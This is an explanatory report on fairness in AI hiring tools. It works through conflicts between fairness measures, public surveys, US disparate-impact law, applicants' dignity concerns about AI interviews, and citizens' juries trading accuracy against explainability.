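Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for the same kind of job. Fifty of the A applicants are qualified, but only 25 of the B applicants are. The employer's screen passes 80% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified people in both groups.

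The screen passes 40 qualified and 10 unqualified people from group A, for a shortlist of 50. It passes 20 qualified and 15 unqualified people from group B, for a shortlist of 35. Qualified applicants have the same chance of passing in both groups, and so do unqualified ones. But the selection rate is 35% for group B and 50% for group A, a ratio of 0.70, which is below the American four-fifths guideline. The shortlists also differ in reliability, since 80% of the people on A's list are qualified, compared with 57% on B's.

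The employer could equalise the selection rates by lowering the pass mark for group B until 50 of its applicants get through. Only five of the 65 people the screen rejected from B were qualified, so at most five of the 15 people added would be qualified, and at least half of B's new shortlist would be unqualified. The employer could instead raise B's pass mark until the same share of each shortlist is qualified. If 16 qualified and four unqualified people from B then got through, B's shortlist would be 80% qualified, like A's, but a qualified applicant from B would be less likely to be shortlisted than one from A.

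| | Group A | Group B, same screen | Group B, 50 shortlisted | Group B, higher pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people shortlisted | 40 | 20 | 20 to 25 | 16 |
| Unqualified people shortlisted | 10 | 15 | 25 to 30 | 4 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 35% | 50% | 20% |
| Chance for the qualified | 80% | 80% | 80% to 100% | 64% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 20% | 33% to 40% | 5% |
| Share of shortlist qualified | 80% | 57% | 40% to 50% | 80% |

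Cutting A's shortlist to 35 would also equalise the selection rates. If the employer dropped 15 of the 50 names at random, a qualified applicant from A would have a 56% chance of being shortlisted instead of 80%, and nobody from B would gain a place.

The four-fifths guideline requires less than full equality. Shortlisting 40 people from group B instead of 35 would meet it, because the ratio would be 0.80. A longer shortlist doesn't guarantee more jobs, though. If the interviewers recognise every qualified person, shortlisting 50 people from group B instead of 35 gives the group at most five more hires, and possibly none.

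### Why the measures conflict

Let *p* be the share of a group's applicants who are qualified, *t* the chance that the screen passes a qualified person, and *f* the chance that it passes an unqualified one. The group's selection rate is then *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*). If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, the gap between their selection rates is:

(*t* − *f*) × (*p* for A − *p* for B)

In the example, the gap is (0.8 − 0.2) × (0.50 − 0.25) = 0.15, which is the 15-percentage-point difference between 50% and 35%. The gap disappears only if both groups have the same share of qualified people, or if *t* equals *f*, in which case the screen is no better than a lottery.

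Reliability works in a similar way. The number of qualified people on a shortlist for every unqualified one is:

(*t* ÷ *f*) × (*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

Group A's shortlist has four qualified people for each unqualified one (4 × 1), and group B's has four for every three (4 × ⅓). If the groups have different shares of qualified applicants and the screen passes some unqualified people, the employer can make the two shortlists equally reliable only by passing qualified or unqualified people at different rates depending on their group.

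A perfect screen would solve most of these problems, but it would make the selection rates less equal. It would pass all 50 qualified applicants from group A, all 25 from group B, and nobody unqualified. Qualified applicants from both groups would therefore have equal chances, and both shortlists would be fully reliable. The ratio of selection rates would be 0.50, further below the guideline than the flawed screen's 0.70. To close that gap without giving up the other kinds of equality, the employer would need to bring in more qualified applicants from group B, for example by advertising elsewhere or offering training.

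The example assumes that someone knows who is qualified. The hiring scenario in *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders* (2024) counts a sales recruit as successful if their sales are high after a year. A real employer can observe sales only for the people it hires. If it relies on managers' ratings, any prejudice in those ratings will affect three of the four measures. Only the selection rate can be calculated without deciding who is qualified, which makes it useful to anyone who suspects that employers have underrated group B. But Poe and Mestari (2024) argue that adjusting software to equalise selection rates is similar to using quotas.

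### Which measures people agree with

Burda and van Otterloo (2026), in *Fairness trade-offs in hiring*, asked 51 people how much they agreed with 12 statements about a hiring scenario. The statements covered the four measures above and two other definitions of fairness. "Fairness through unawareness" means leaving sensitive details such as sex or ethnicity out of the decision, and "individual fairness" means giving similar people similar results.

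Respondents broadly supported leaving out sensitive details. They also broadly supported giving qualified people the same chance of being selected whatever their group, and unqualified people the same chance of being selected by mistake. They were divided over selecting the same share of each group when the groups had different shares of qualified people.

The screen in the worked example would satisfy most of these respondents if it didn't use group membership. Qualified people pass at the same rate in both groups, and so do unqualified people. But the screen shortlists 50 people from A and 35 from B. Someone who supports its rules may still dislike that result, and respondents can agree with separate statements without having to choose between the rules and the result.

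Leaving out sensitive details can also conflict with the other things respondents wanted. An employer that never records applicants' sex can't check whether its screen gives qualified men and women equal chances. It could record sex for this check and leave it out of the scoring, but then it couldn't set different pass marks for different groups.

With 51 respondents, the margin of error on any percentage would be about 14 points either way even if they were a random sample of the public. The survey is more useful for finding out what a particular employer's applicants and staff want, which is how Burda and van Otterloo propose to use it. They match people's preferences to measures that engineers can build into a system.

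Preferences also vary with the decision. According to research cited by Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, people favoured equal false-positive rates across groups for software that advises on bail. For software that predicts child maltreatment, they wanted equal rates of both false positives and false negatives. For loans, they preferred decisions that took account of how likely each applicant was to repay. Results from other fields are therefore weak evidence about hiring.

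### Should software favour groups that have faced discrimination?

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, ran two experiments with 1,193 Americans, 598 of whom read about hiring and 595 about bail. In the hiring experiment, software trained on past human decisions scored CVs and cover letters and recommended people for interview. Participants read one of four versions:

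- The "fair" algorithm was equally likely to recommend similar candidates from any group.
- The "affirmative" algorithm was more likely to recommend a candidate from a historically marginalised group over a similarly qualified one from another group.
- The "discriminatory" algorithm favoured historically privileged groups in the same way.
- A control version gave no information about how the algorithm treated groups.

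The researchers didn't use the words "affirmative" or "discriminatory" in the descriptions and didn't name any groups. Participants then rated the algorithm's fairness and objectivity, and how much they trusted and supported it.

In hiring, the fair algorithm scored higher than the affirmative and discriminatory ones on all four ratings. The affirmative algorithm, which favoured marginalised groups, scored higher than the discriminatory one. But on average, people thought it less fair and less objective than the control version, which came with no information about how it treated different groups.

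Liberals and conservatives had similar views of the fair algorithm. More liberal participants trusted and supported the affirmative algorithm more and rated the discriminatory one worse. Lima and colleagues conclude that liberals saw the affirmative algorithm as positively as the fair one, while conservatives thought it as unfair as the discriminatory one. This slightly overstates the contrast, because participants' politics were not clearly related to how fair or objective they rated the affirmative algorithm. The political differences were modest. The type of algorithm accounted for about 17% to 19% of the variation in ratings of fairness, objectivity and support, while political differences in reactions to each type accounted for 2% to 3%.

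Participants' race and gender made no clear difference to their views of hiring algorithms. In the bail experiment, by contrast, participants who were not White rated the affirmative algorithm more highly than White participants did, while politics had no clear effect. Lima and colleagues suggest that the results differ because race is more prominent in American debates about criminal justice, whereas debates about hiring also concern sex and other characteristics.

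People may disagree politically partly because they differ on who has suffered discrimination. When asked which groups came to mind as historically marginalised, 82% of participants across both experiments mentioned racial minorities, 23% women or men, 16% people on low incomes and 13% LGBTQ+ people. In the hiring experiment, liberals were more likely to mention each of these groups. People who can't think of a group that employers have treated unfairly have little reason to want software to make up for past discrimination.

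Explaining past discrimination didn't change people's views. Participants who first read two paragraphs about companies refusing to hire people from marginalised groups rated the algorithms much as others did. In the hiring experiment, the researchers recruited these participants a week after the rest, so the comparison is slightly weaker than a fully randomised one. But in the bail experiment, they recruited everyone at the same time and also found no effect.

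The popularity of the fair algorithm does not show which of the four measures people prefer. Participants knew it treated similar candidates alike, but not that such an algorithm might shortlist 50 people from one group and 35 from another. Some might have liked it less if they had seen those numbers. The sample also leaned slightly liberal, so average support for affirmative algorithms could be lower among Americans in general.

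### Fairness against accuracy, privacy and manipulation

Equal treatment can also conflict with other things people want from hiring software. For example, techniques that protect the people whose records were used to train a system can make it less accurate for minorities. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, asked 777 Americans to make such choices about one of four uses of automated decision-making, including hiring. In the hiring scenario, a company used software to predict whether an applicant would be a bad fit. Before considering any trade-offs, 76% found it acceptable for people to make this judgement, and 44% for software to make it.

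Each participant then chose between four versions of the software. At one extreme, it strongly favoured brunettes but otherwise gave correct results. At the other, its results were highly incorrect but it didn't favour brunettes. The other two versions fell in between, and there was no neutral answer.

| Choice in the job scenario | What most people put first |
|---|---|
| Avoiding bias or giving accurate results | Accuracy, 68% |
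| Avoiding bias or hiding whether a person's sensitive data was used in training | Avoiding bias, 76% |
| Avoiding bias or hiding how many women were in the training data | Avoiding bias, 67% |
| Avoiding bias or preventing manipulation | Avoiding bias, 51% |
| Preventing manipulation or giving accurate results | Accuracy, 72% |
| Preventing manipulation or hiding whether a person's sensitive data was used in training | Preventing manipulation, 57% |
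| Preventing manipulation or hiding how many women were in the training data | Privacy, 53% |

Participants tended to put accuracy first and privacy last, and gave avoiding bias and preventing manipulation about equal priority. Manipulation meant someone altering the system to give false results, such as a hiring manager who wanted certain applicants to score higher. If the researchers divided the sample evenly, about 97 people made each choice, so the results of 51%, 53% and 57% are too close to 50% to show a clear preference.

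The 68% who put accuracy ahead of avoiding bias may not have been willing to accept sexism or racism. The question was about hair colour, a much less serious basis for discrimination, and the researchers deliberately described bias as "favouring" one group, which some participants across the study thought better than harming a group. In hiring, though, giving a place to a favoured applicant means somebody else loses it. Many participants also thought inaccurate results were unfair in themselves, so they may have seen the choice as between unfairness to some applicants and unfairness to everyone.

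The 76% result probably reflects views about criminal records more than views about privacy in general. In the job scenario, the sensitive data was a person's criminal background, and one participant wrote that this "should be taken into consideration during the hiring process". Some participants seem to have misunderstood the choice. One feared that a system that kept this information private would hire people with criminal records, but the choice was about the privacy of people in the training data, not applicants. In the mortgage scenario, where the sensitive data was membership of a minority, 60% put privacy ahead of avoiding bias.

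### What public preferences can settle

Surveys can show which mistakes people consider worse. In the worked example, an employer that wants to give qualified applicants from B a better chance must also interview more unqualified people. Whether that is worth it depends on values, and applicants' views deserve weight because they are harmed by wrong rejections. Without survey evidence, whoever sets the pass mark makes this choice, often without realising it.

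But a vote can't establish who is qualified, whether the screen is accurate, or why only 25 people from B are qualified. If the reason is that schools or earlier employers treated people from B badly, some people will want this employer to make up for that, while others will want it to judge applicants as they are now. Majority support also doesn't remove a minority's legal rights. If the software in the study by Bosri and colleagues had favoured white applicants instead of brunettes, discrimination law would still apply no matter how many people preferred the more accurate version.

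American law does not require equal selection rates, although the four-fifths guideline can give that impression. Someone who challenges a large gap must first show that a particular practice caused it. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. If the employer succeeds, the complainant can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative that would produce a smaller gap. The employer in the worked example could defend its ratio of 0.70 by proving that the screen passes 80% of qualified people and only 20% of unqualified people.

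The US government now wants to limit employers' liability for such gaps. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), argues that the agency's current guidelines are unconstitutional because they can make an employer liable for unequal results without regard to its likely intent. The opinion would presume that a selection method is related to the job unless the method is irrational or arbitrary. It also argues that fear of liability pushes employers to discriminate by race, and cites the fire department in New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that throwing out the results was unlawful discrimination because the department lacked strong evidence that using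 them would have made it liable.

The opinion doesn't change the statute. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the agency planned to rescind the guidelines containing the four-fifths rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, but individuals and states could still bring claims over unequal results. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review.

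An employer that deliberately favours group B takes a different legal risk. Lima and colleagues think their affirmative algorithm would probably be illegal in the United States, although EU law might allow something similar. The EEOC has also withdrawn its guidance on voluntary affirmative action (National Law Review, *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidance for Employers*, 2026).

Both sides in the American dispute say they want employers to choose people who can do the job. In the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche says the opinion will let businesses "hire based on performance". Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the existing law on similar grounds in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She writes that the one question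 about any screen under that law is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" The two sides disagree about who should have to prove whether a screen is related to the job. Applicants rarely have the data to show that it is unrelated, so a rule that presumes it is related would leave many unable to challenge it.

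## Why do some people find automated assessment undignified?

A hiring tool can pick capable people, treat every group equally and still leave applicants feeling insulted. *Respect as a Lens for the Design of AI Systems* distinguishes fairness, which mainly concerns who gets benefits or punishments, from respect, which concerns how people regard and treat one another. Complaints about dignity are about respect in this sense.

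Job seekers in the ICO's focus groups called automated assessment impersonal. People who say this may have any of four complaints in mind. To separate them, it helps to imagine a perfectly accurate tool, one that picks everyone who can do the job and nobody who can't.

| Complaint | What the applicant might say | If the tool were perfectly accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction to a number | "The score leaves out things that matter about me" | Mostly disappears |
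| No chance to present oneself | "I couldn't explain, ask or persuade" | Partly remains |
| Not worth a person's time | "I made an effort and nobody there did" | Remains |
| Watching and analysis | "Software examined my face, voice or mood" | Remains, and may get worse |

### Reduction to a number

For *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues asked 19 people in a small British city to think aloud about 15 invented cases in which a computer had decided against somebody, for instance by refusing a loan or a promotion. The title comes from a participant who objected that the computer had ignored a man's actual ability. Another said sarcastically that an automatic refusal of promotion "really makes you feel like a valued employee".

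Many of the other objections were about missing information. One participant thought the bank should know more about its customer and suggested more questions or a more complicated algorithm, so a better tool could satisfy that person. The study is weaker evidence about dignity than its title suggests, because none of the cases concerned hiring and the remarks came from only 19 people. Two online experiments followed, with 325 and 65 people, but the researchers had dropped some questions about personal treatment because people found them hard to apply to a computer.

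Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, tested whether people expect algorithms to ignore whatever is hard to count, and so to judge without context. In one experiment, 199 people read that a company had promoted or laid off half its workforce, with either managers or an algorithm choosing whom. They rated the process less fair when the algorithm chose (4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7) than when managers did (4.9). They thought the algorithm considered more factors than managers did (about 7.5 against 6) and gave similar weight to countable ones such as hours worked, but less weight to leadership, attitude and potential.

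Human decision-makers who rely on numbers face the same complaint. In a second experiment, 1,654 employees of a private university read about a new process for deciding promotions, layoffs and pay. They rated its fairness 3.30 when it used measures such as hours worked, and 3.58 when it used qualities such as leadership. The difference between an algorithm (3.35) and a human team (3.52) was smaller. The choice of criteria therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as whether a person or an algorithm applied them.

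The gap was much larger when *Applicants' Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-driven Hiring Procedures* (Lavanchy, Reichert and colleagues, 2023) asked people to imagine applying for a job themselves. On a scale from 0 to 10, 249 people rated the fairness of CV screening by a hiring manager at 7.95 on average. They rated screening by a manager with an algorithm's help at 4.97, and screening by an algorithm alone at 3.79. In another of the paper's four experiments, with 282 people, the belief that an algorithm would miss what was unique about them accounted for 31% to 48% of the gap, depending on how it was calculated.

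Telling people that the tool is perceptive may not help much. In another experiment, with 270 people, some read that the manager or the software could understand the "meaning and nuances" of a CV. This narrowed the gap by about one point, which could be due to chance, and part of the narrowing came from lower ratings for the manager. These experiments were also done before ChatGPT, when many people probably pictured a keyword search. Some current tools can read a whole CV in context, so the belief that software can't do this is partly out of date.

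### No chance to present oneself

Some applicants want to make their case to someone who can respond. For *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues held five three-hour workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most of the researchers worked for Google or the polling company Ipsos. Job screening was one of four scenarios, and the title comes from a Finnish participant's worry about AI.

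A British participant preferred a human recruiter because an applicant could offer a deal such as "Hire me, for a month", and the employer could find someone else if it didn't work out. Woodruff and colleagues call this "negotiability", the chance to ask a decision-maker to go beyond the usual criteria. Unlike in an ordinary appeal, the applicant doesn't have to show that the employer made a mistake. She may want leniency after a bad year, or a chance to learn a missing skill.

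A perfectly accurate tool would already take into account how quickly an applicant could learn a skill she lacks. But it would not satisfy an applicant who wants leniency, or one who wants a hearing whatever the result.

AI interviews, in which applicants answer an AI system without a live interviewer, seem to offer a chance to be heard, but many applicants find them rigid. For *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little*, Sakib, Rayasam and Dey (2026) analysed 18,285 posts, comments and replies from 11 Reddit forums and interviewed 17 people. Experience with chatbots had led applicants to expect a real conversation, and the AI interviews disappointed them. Some neurodivergent people said the format excluded them.

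The researchers then tested small changes with 180 people. Letting applicants edit their answers made them feel more in control and more competent. Re-recording was useful but sometimes frustrating, and offering both options made it harder to decide what to do. With 30 people in each group, these results are tentative, but they suggest that employers can give applicants more say over how they come across without hiring more interviewers.

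### Not worth a person's time

Some people object to algorithmic screening even when it shortlists them. Lavanchy and colleagues told 272 people that an imagined employer had shortlisted or rejected them, and then told them whether a manager or an algorithm had screened their CV. Those shortlisted by a manager rated the fairness of the process 7.30 out of 10, while those shortlisted by an algorithm rated it 5.11. People shortlisted by the algorithm were not significantly more positive than people rejected by a manager. One person the algorithm had shortlisted felt that "the emotions I put into applying for the position were wasted".

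That remark fits the complaint that nobody spent time on the application. The ratings are harder to interpret, because Lavanchy and colleagues didn't measure respect, and a successful applicant may still think the tool misjudges others.

*What algorithmic evaluation fails to deliver* (Chun, De Cremer and colleagues, 2024) found that job applicants felt treated with less respect by AI evaluators than by human ones. The first study surveyed 197 Americans who had been through a real job interview in the past year, about half with an AI interviewer and half with a person on Zoom. Respectful treatment was rated 3.91 out of 5 on average for the AI interviews and 4.61 for the human ones. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for the length of the interview, the salary and whether the person got an offer. A second study asked 195 people whose hiring process had included both kinds of evaluator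 to recall one of them, chosen at random. The average ratings were 3.80 for the AI and 4.30 for the human.

People also rated the AI interviews as more biased, but that difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for respect, while the difference in respect remained after they accounted for bias. Chun and colleagues conclude that disrespect is the more basic problem. This is plausible, but the two ratings were closely related, especially in the first study, so it's unclear from the statistics which feeling came first. In a later study, participants' sense that AI did not properly consider their individual characteristics explained the effect on respect.

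People who had done AI interviews mostly felt respected, with an average score of 3.91 out of 5, though less so than people interviewed by a human. Views on Reddit were harsher. About a quarter of the entries that Sakib and colleagues analysed concerned disrespect, but half of those came from r/antiwork and r/recruitinghell, two forums where people go to complain. In the other nine forums, about 18% of entries concerned disrespect.

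Token human involvement probably won't satisfy people who want someone's attention. Newman and colleagues asked 189 people about a company's way of setting bonuses. Participants viewed a process in which staff could adjust an algorithm's figures by up to 10% much like one run by the algorithm alone. But if staff made the decision and could consult an algorithm, participants viewed it much like a purely human process.

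### Analysis of faces, voices and moods

Applicants decide what to put in a CV but have much less control over what their face or voice reveals. As the first section explained, emotion analysis has little or no scientific support. Sakib and colleagues add that it can penalise people whose expressions differ from the dominant norm, including many neurodivergent applicants and people from other cultures. Lau and colleagues cite research by Pyle and colleagues in which candidates felt emotion analysis in video interviews was unjust, partly because of how it treated them.

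Even a tool that read emotions accurately could reveal grief, illness or fear that the applicant wanted to keep private. American law already restricts a similar intrusion through the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which forbids private employers from using most lie detector tests. Lavanchy and colleagues cite these tests as an example of a method that people consider disrespectful and demeaning. Lie detectors are also unreliable, so the ban doesn't prove that lawmakers would have rejected an accurate one.

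People may accept similar scrutiny from a human. Newman and colleagues asked 213 students to prepare for a five-minute video interview that could lead to job opportunities. Some were told that half the score would depend on facial expressions, posture and tone of voice, and half on what they said. This made the process seem fairer when the evaluator was human, but not when it was an algorithm. The students expected only to record a video, so the difference can't be explained by an applicant's ability to watch a human interviewer in return.

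### Do employers owe applicants individual treatment?

Several of these complaints rest on the philosophical argument that people have a claim to be treated as individuals. JURIST's *Can Algorithms Respect Human Dignity?* (2026) makes this argument about criminal courts, where defendants should be "judged as individuals rather than statistical probabilities". In hiring, the argument is that other people's records show only what tends to happen in a group, while each applicant makes her own choices and may depart from the pattern. An employer that rejects her on the pattern alone ignores those choices, so it owes her a look at her own record even if the pattern is usually right. Equal treatment alone doesn't meet this claim. Orwat (2024) notes that anti-discrimination law also aims to protect human dignity and people's freedom to develop their own personality.

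Taken strictly, the argument against judging applicants by generalising from other people would rule out all hiring. A recruiter who values an accounting degree is relying on how earlier graduates turned out. Even a work sample is useful only because people who did well on such samples have tended to do well in the job.

One can still defend the more modest claim that employers should use evidence of what the applicant herself has done, where they can reasonably get it, and let her correct or add to it. Some participants in the study by Binns and colleagues made a similar distinction. One thought it unfair to judge an employee by a similar colleague's performance, while another accepted refusing a loan to someone who had failed to repay earlier debts. By this standard, software that marks a relevant skills test treats applicants more individually than a recruiter who favours graduates of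 her own university.

Defenders of hiring software can also reply that recruiters skim and ignore applications. The reply is strong for early screening of popular vacancies, such as the one with 34,493 applicants, where most people would get no human attention even without AI. In most of the experiments by Lavanchy and colleagues, participants assigned a human screener read only that "the hiring manager" would screen CVs, and may have imagined a careful reader. The gap between reactions to human and AI screening might have been smaller if they had read that the manager would spend a few seconds on each CV.

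The reply is weaker for interviews, because the people surveyed by Chun and colleagues were rating actual conversations with recruiters rather than an ideal. Even so, an applicant loses something when an AI interview replaces one in person, but loses only the time it takes if the employer would otherwise have ignored her.

Consistency can also be a form of respect. When an employer applies the same rule to everyone, applicants don't have to charm a recruiter or know the right person. One American in the workshops run by Woodruff and colleagues missed the days when a bank manager might lend to somebody because "I know your family". That practice would have disadvantaged people whose families the manager didn't know. Room to negotiate favors people who are confident or well connected, unless the employer gives everyone the same opportunity to explain themselves.

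Views on consistency may also depend on how well people expect to do. In *Consumer Preference for Algorithmic vs. Human Evaluation* (2024), people with stronger loan or rental applications leaned more towards an algorithm, and in the rental study this was explained by a preference for consistency over flexibility. Some participants in the workshops liked human inconsistency because a second person might say yes. If job applicants reason the same way, they want individual treatment partly because they hope it will get them a better result.

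### Does a friendlier interviewer help?

A warm avatar can make an AI interview more pleasant without resolving any of the four complaints. Sakib and colleagues cite research in which warm avatars and informative feedback made people feel more fairly and respectfully treated, but they warn that such changes "often remain cosmetic". Applicants may still not know how the employer will judge them, and they may have little control over it.

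In the experiment by Lau and colleagues with lifelike AI interviewers, participants' trust was high after the interview regardless of how the avatar looked. But participants who shared only the avatar's race or only its sex judged the process less fair than those who shared both or neither. It would therefore be hard for an employer to choose one face that suits everyone. To match the avatar to each applicant, the employer would have to know or guess the applicant's race and sex, which many people want hiring software to leave out.

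Personal messages have a similar limit. In the design test by Sakib and colleagues, participants found encouraging feedback supportive, and found feedback that evaluated their answers helpful but distant. Evaluation at least gives applicants something they can use. A message saying "we enjoyed reading your application" when nobody read it hides the lack of attention, and applicants who find out may feel more insulted. A fair test of a friendly message is whether applicants would still appreciate it if they knew how the employer had produced it.

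### Complaints people might trade, and refusals

Someone who dislikes a tool because it leaves out context may accept it after seeing good evidence that it recognises unusual candidates. Applicants who want to present themselves could be partly satisfied by measures such as editable answers or a box for explaining special circumstances. Lack of human attention is harder to make up for, but an applicant might accept an AI interview if it gave her a chance she would not otherwise have had and a person then read the result.

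Of the forms of automated assessment, face and emotion analysis comes closest to giving applicants grounds to refuse. An applicant who considers it an intrusion has no reason to change her mind if it becomes more accurate. There is also little evidence that it works, so employers have little to offer in return for the intrusion.

Some people object to machines interviewing humans at all. In *Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing* (2026), a study of research interviews, one participant called it "very impolite and disrespectful" and thought that only people should interview people. Improving the software would not satisfy that objection. It is unclear how many job applicants share it, because the researchers in these studies did not ask what benefit would make up for the loss of human attention.

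People who rate automated assessment poorly won't necessarily refuse it. In the first experiment by Lavanchy and colleagues, people facing an algorithm were about as likely to say they would apply as people facing a manager, though they may have been thinking mostly of the job. Applying also doesn't mean that people approve. Sakib and colleagues found that people who went along with AI interviews mainly did so reluctantly, not because they trusted them.

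Whether applicants have alternatives also affects what they will put up with. One German participant in the workshops cared less about transparency in hiring than in criminal justice, because a rejected applicant can try other companies. Another pointed out that if every company used the same AI, sending a thousand applications would be no better than sending a hundred. People who object on principle can avoid these tools only while enough employers still have a person read applications.

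## How much accuracy would people give up for an explanation?

In the most thorough test of this question, three-quarters of participants were willing to give up some accuracy for at least a partial explanation of hiring decisions, but only a fifth would accept a tool less accurate than human experts. For medical decisions, most of the same people wanted the most accurate tool, even if nobody could explain its results.

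### Two juries and three imaginary systems

The participants were 36 members of two citizens' juries, one in Coventry and one in Manchester. Each jury met for five days in February or early March 2019, according to the Jefferson Center, the American organisation that helped design the juries. The ICO and a patient safety research centre at the University of Manchester commissioned them. The ICO wanted the results for guidance it was writing with The Alan Turing Institute on how organisations should explain AI decisions.

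The jurors had to decide whether AI decisions should come with an explanation even when this makes them less accurate. They first heard from experts on the trade-off and on data protection law, then from one expert who argued for accuracy and one who argued for explanation. Over the next two days they considered four uses of AI, including shortlisting job applicants for a private company. For each use, they watched interviews with people who knew the field, questioned a computer scientist, discussed the options in small groups and voted anonymously.

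The choice was always between the same three invented systems, whose accuracy levels appear in the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019). One was 75% accurate, which was worse than a human expert, but anyone could trace its reasoning from start to finish. Another was 85% accurate, about as good as an expert, and showed which factors mattered but not how. The last was 95% accurate, better than an expert, and gave no explanation. van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report the votes:

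| Use of AI | Full explanation, 75% accurate | Partial explanation, 85% accurate | No explanation, 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The three systems would make 25, 15 and 5 mistakes in every 100 decisions. The 20 jurors who chose the middle system for hiring therefore accepted three times as many mistakes as the most accurate system would make, and the seven who wanted a full explanation accepted five times as many.

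The two juries voted alike on the other uses but not on hiring. Manchester's jurors split evenly, six for each system, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose the middle one. Jurors influence one another over days of discussion, so the hiring result is closer to two observations than to 36 independent ones, and a third jury might have favoured a different system. We can be much more confident that jurors prefer accuracy in stroke diagnosis, where the two juries agreed.

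### Why hiring differed from medicine

Jurors cared less about accuracy in hiring because they doubted that a vacancy has one best candidate. If several applicants could do the job well, choosing the second best does the employer little harm. They also thought greater accuracy would mainly help recruitment companies' reputations and might not help applicants.

Two-thirds of the 36 jurors thought it very or fairly important for a job applicant to receive an explanation, while 10 thought the same for a stroke patient. An explanation could help a rejected applicant do better next time. One juror said that feedback "gives me motivation to improve and hone my skills for the future". A stroke patient needs fast treatment and can't use the explanation to change the diagnosis.

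Many jurors also hoped explanations would expose bias. They considered records of past hiring more subjective than medical data, and thought people could challenge a biased result more easily if they knew what had led to it. Others believed the more accurate system was fairer because it would analyse every applicant's data the same way, though an accurate tool can still reproduce a manager's prejudice.

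No juror thought that every AI decision needed an explanation, and only one wanted AI to explain decisions that a human normally wouldn't. Applied strictly, a standard based on what humans normally explain would exempt employers who never give reasons to the people they reject early on. The jurors' votes on hiring suggest that they either imagined a recruiter who gives reasons or wanted AI to improve on current practice.

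### What could have swayed the vote

The organisers chose the accuracy levels to give jurors a clear choice, and real tools may perform quite differently. A single accuracy figure also doesn't show who is harmed by the mistakes. If 10 of 100 applicants are suitable, a tool that rejects all 100 is right 90 times. It would be more accurate than the middle system, even though it would reject every suitable applicant.

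The witnesses also differed between uses. On the medical cases, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from the Stroke Association. On hiring, they heard from recruitment agency staff, who use such tools, but not from anyone a tool had rejected. Hearing from a rejected applicant might have made jurors care more about explanations, or more about avoiding mistaken rejections.

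The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute acknowledge they may have overstated the accuracy of some systems, and left out how reliably the systems would cope with unusual conditions. They also think their questions encouraged jurors to picture the majority whom a system judges correctly. All this probably favoured accuracy, so the votes may understate the demand for explanations. But the organisers found 32 of the 36 jurors through a job website, so many may have been looking for work and unusually keen on feedback.

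McGrath (2021), in *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence*, interprets the juries' findings as ambivalent and argues that other forms of explanation might have changed them. The hiring vote partly supports this. The middle system was the most popular, but it offered little of the personal feedback that jurors wanted. Some pointed out that it "could tell you that you didn't meet essential criteria" but not which ones. Jurors did not have the option to vote for a system with both expert-level accuracy and useful feedback.

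### Does an accurate hiring tool have to be hard to explain?

A system that is both accurate and explainable may be possible. Complex models can find patterns that simple ones miss, but only if the data contain them. An article on INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's research site, describes a large comparison of simple and complex models in which there was often no trade-off between accuracy and explanation. Van der Veer and colleagues say that in medicine, too, simple models are sometimes about as accurate as complex ones.

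There are good reasons to expect this in much of hiring. Many screening tools rely on a short list of facts, such as qualifications, years of experience and test scores. What happens after someone is hired also depends on their manager, colleagues and luck, none of which appears in the application. A complex model can't predict these things from a CV any better than a simple one, and it may pick up chance patterns among past recruits.

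Suppose an employer awards up to 40 points for a skills test, 30 for relevant experience and 30 for qualifications, with a pass mark of 60. An applicant who scores 25, 20 and 10 gets 55 in total and is rejected. The calculation also explains the decision, because it shows her that she was five points short and that a better test result would have got her through.

Interview transcripts and written answers are harder to score, because the software must interpret language before it can award points. An employer could have a language model grade each skill separately, then add up the grades using a published formula. Applicants would know how the grades led to the result, though they might not know why the model gave each grade. To check whether this reduces accuracy, the employer could compare the formula with a more complex model on past applications that it didn't use to build either.

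Explanations can even improve decisions when a person works with the software. *Accuracy is not all you need!* argues that accurate but unexplained systems can lead to worse final decisions because people find them hard to work with. A recruiter who sees only a low score can't tell whether to trust it. But if she knows the software deducted points for a year without work, and the cover letter says the applicant spent that year on a professional course, she can correct the score.

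Recruiters may not want an explanation, however. In an experiment described in *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and used an AI's predictions to decide on real $10,000 loans. Those who learned that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers were more likely to overrule it. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, participants sought out the predictions and avoided the explanations. Recruiters may do the same if employers reward them only for filling vacancies quickly.

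### What people choose outside a jury

Surveys suggest that people who have not spent days discussing the subject want explanations but put accuracy first. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. "Interpretability" here means that someone can explain the AI's decision in non-technical terms.

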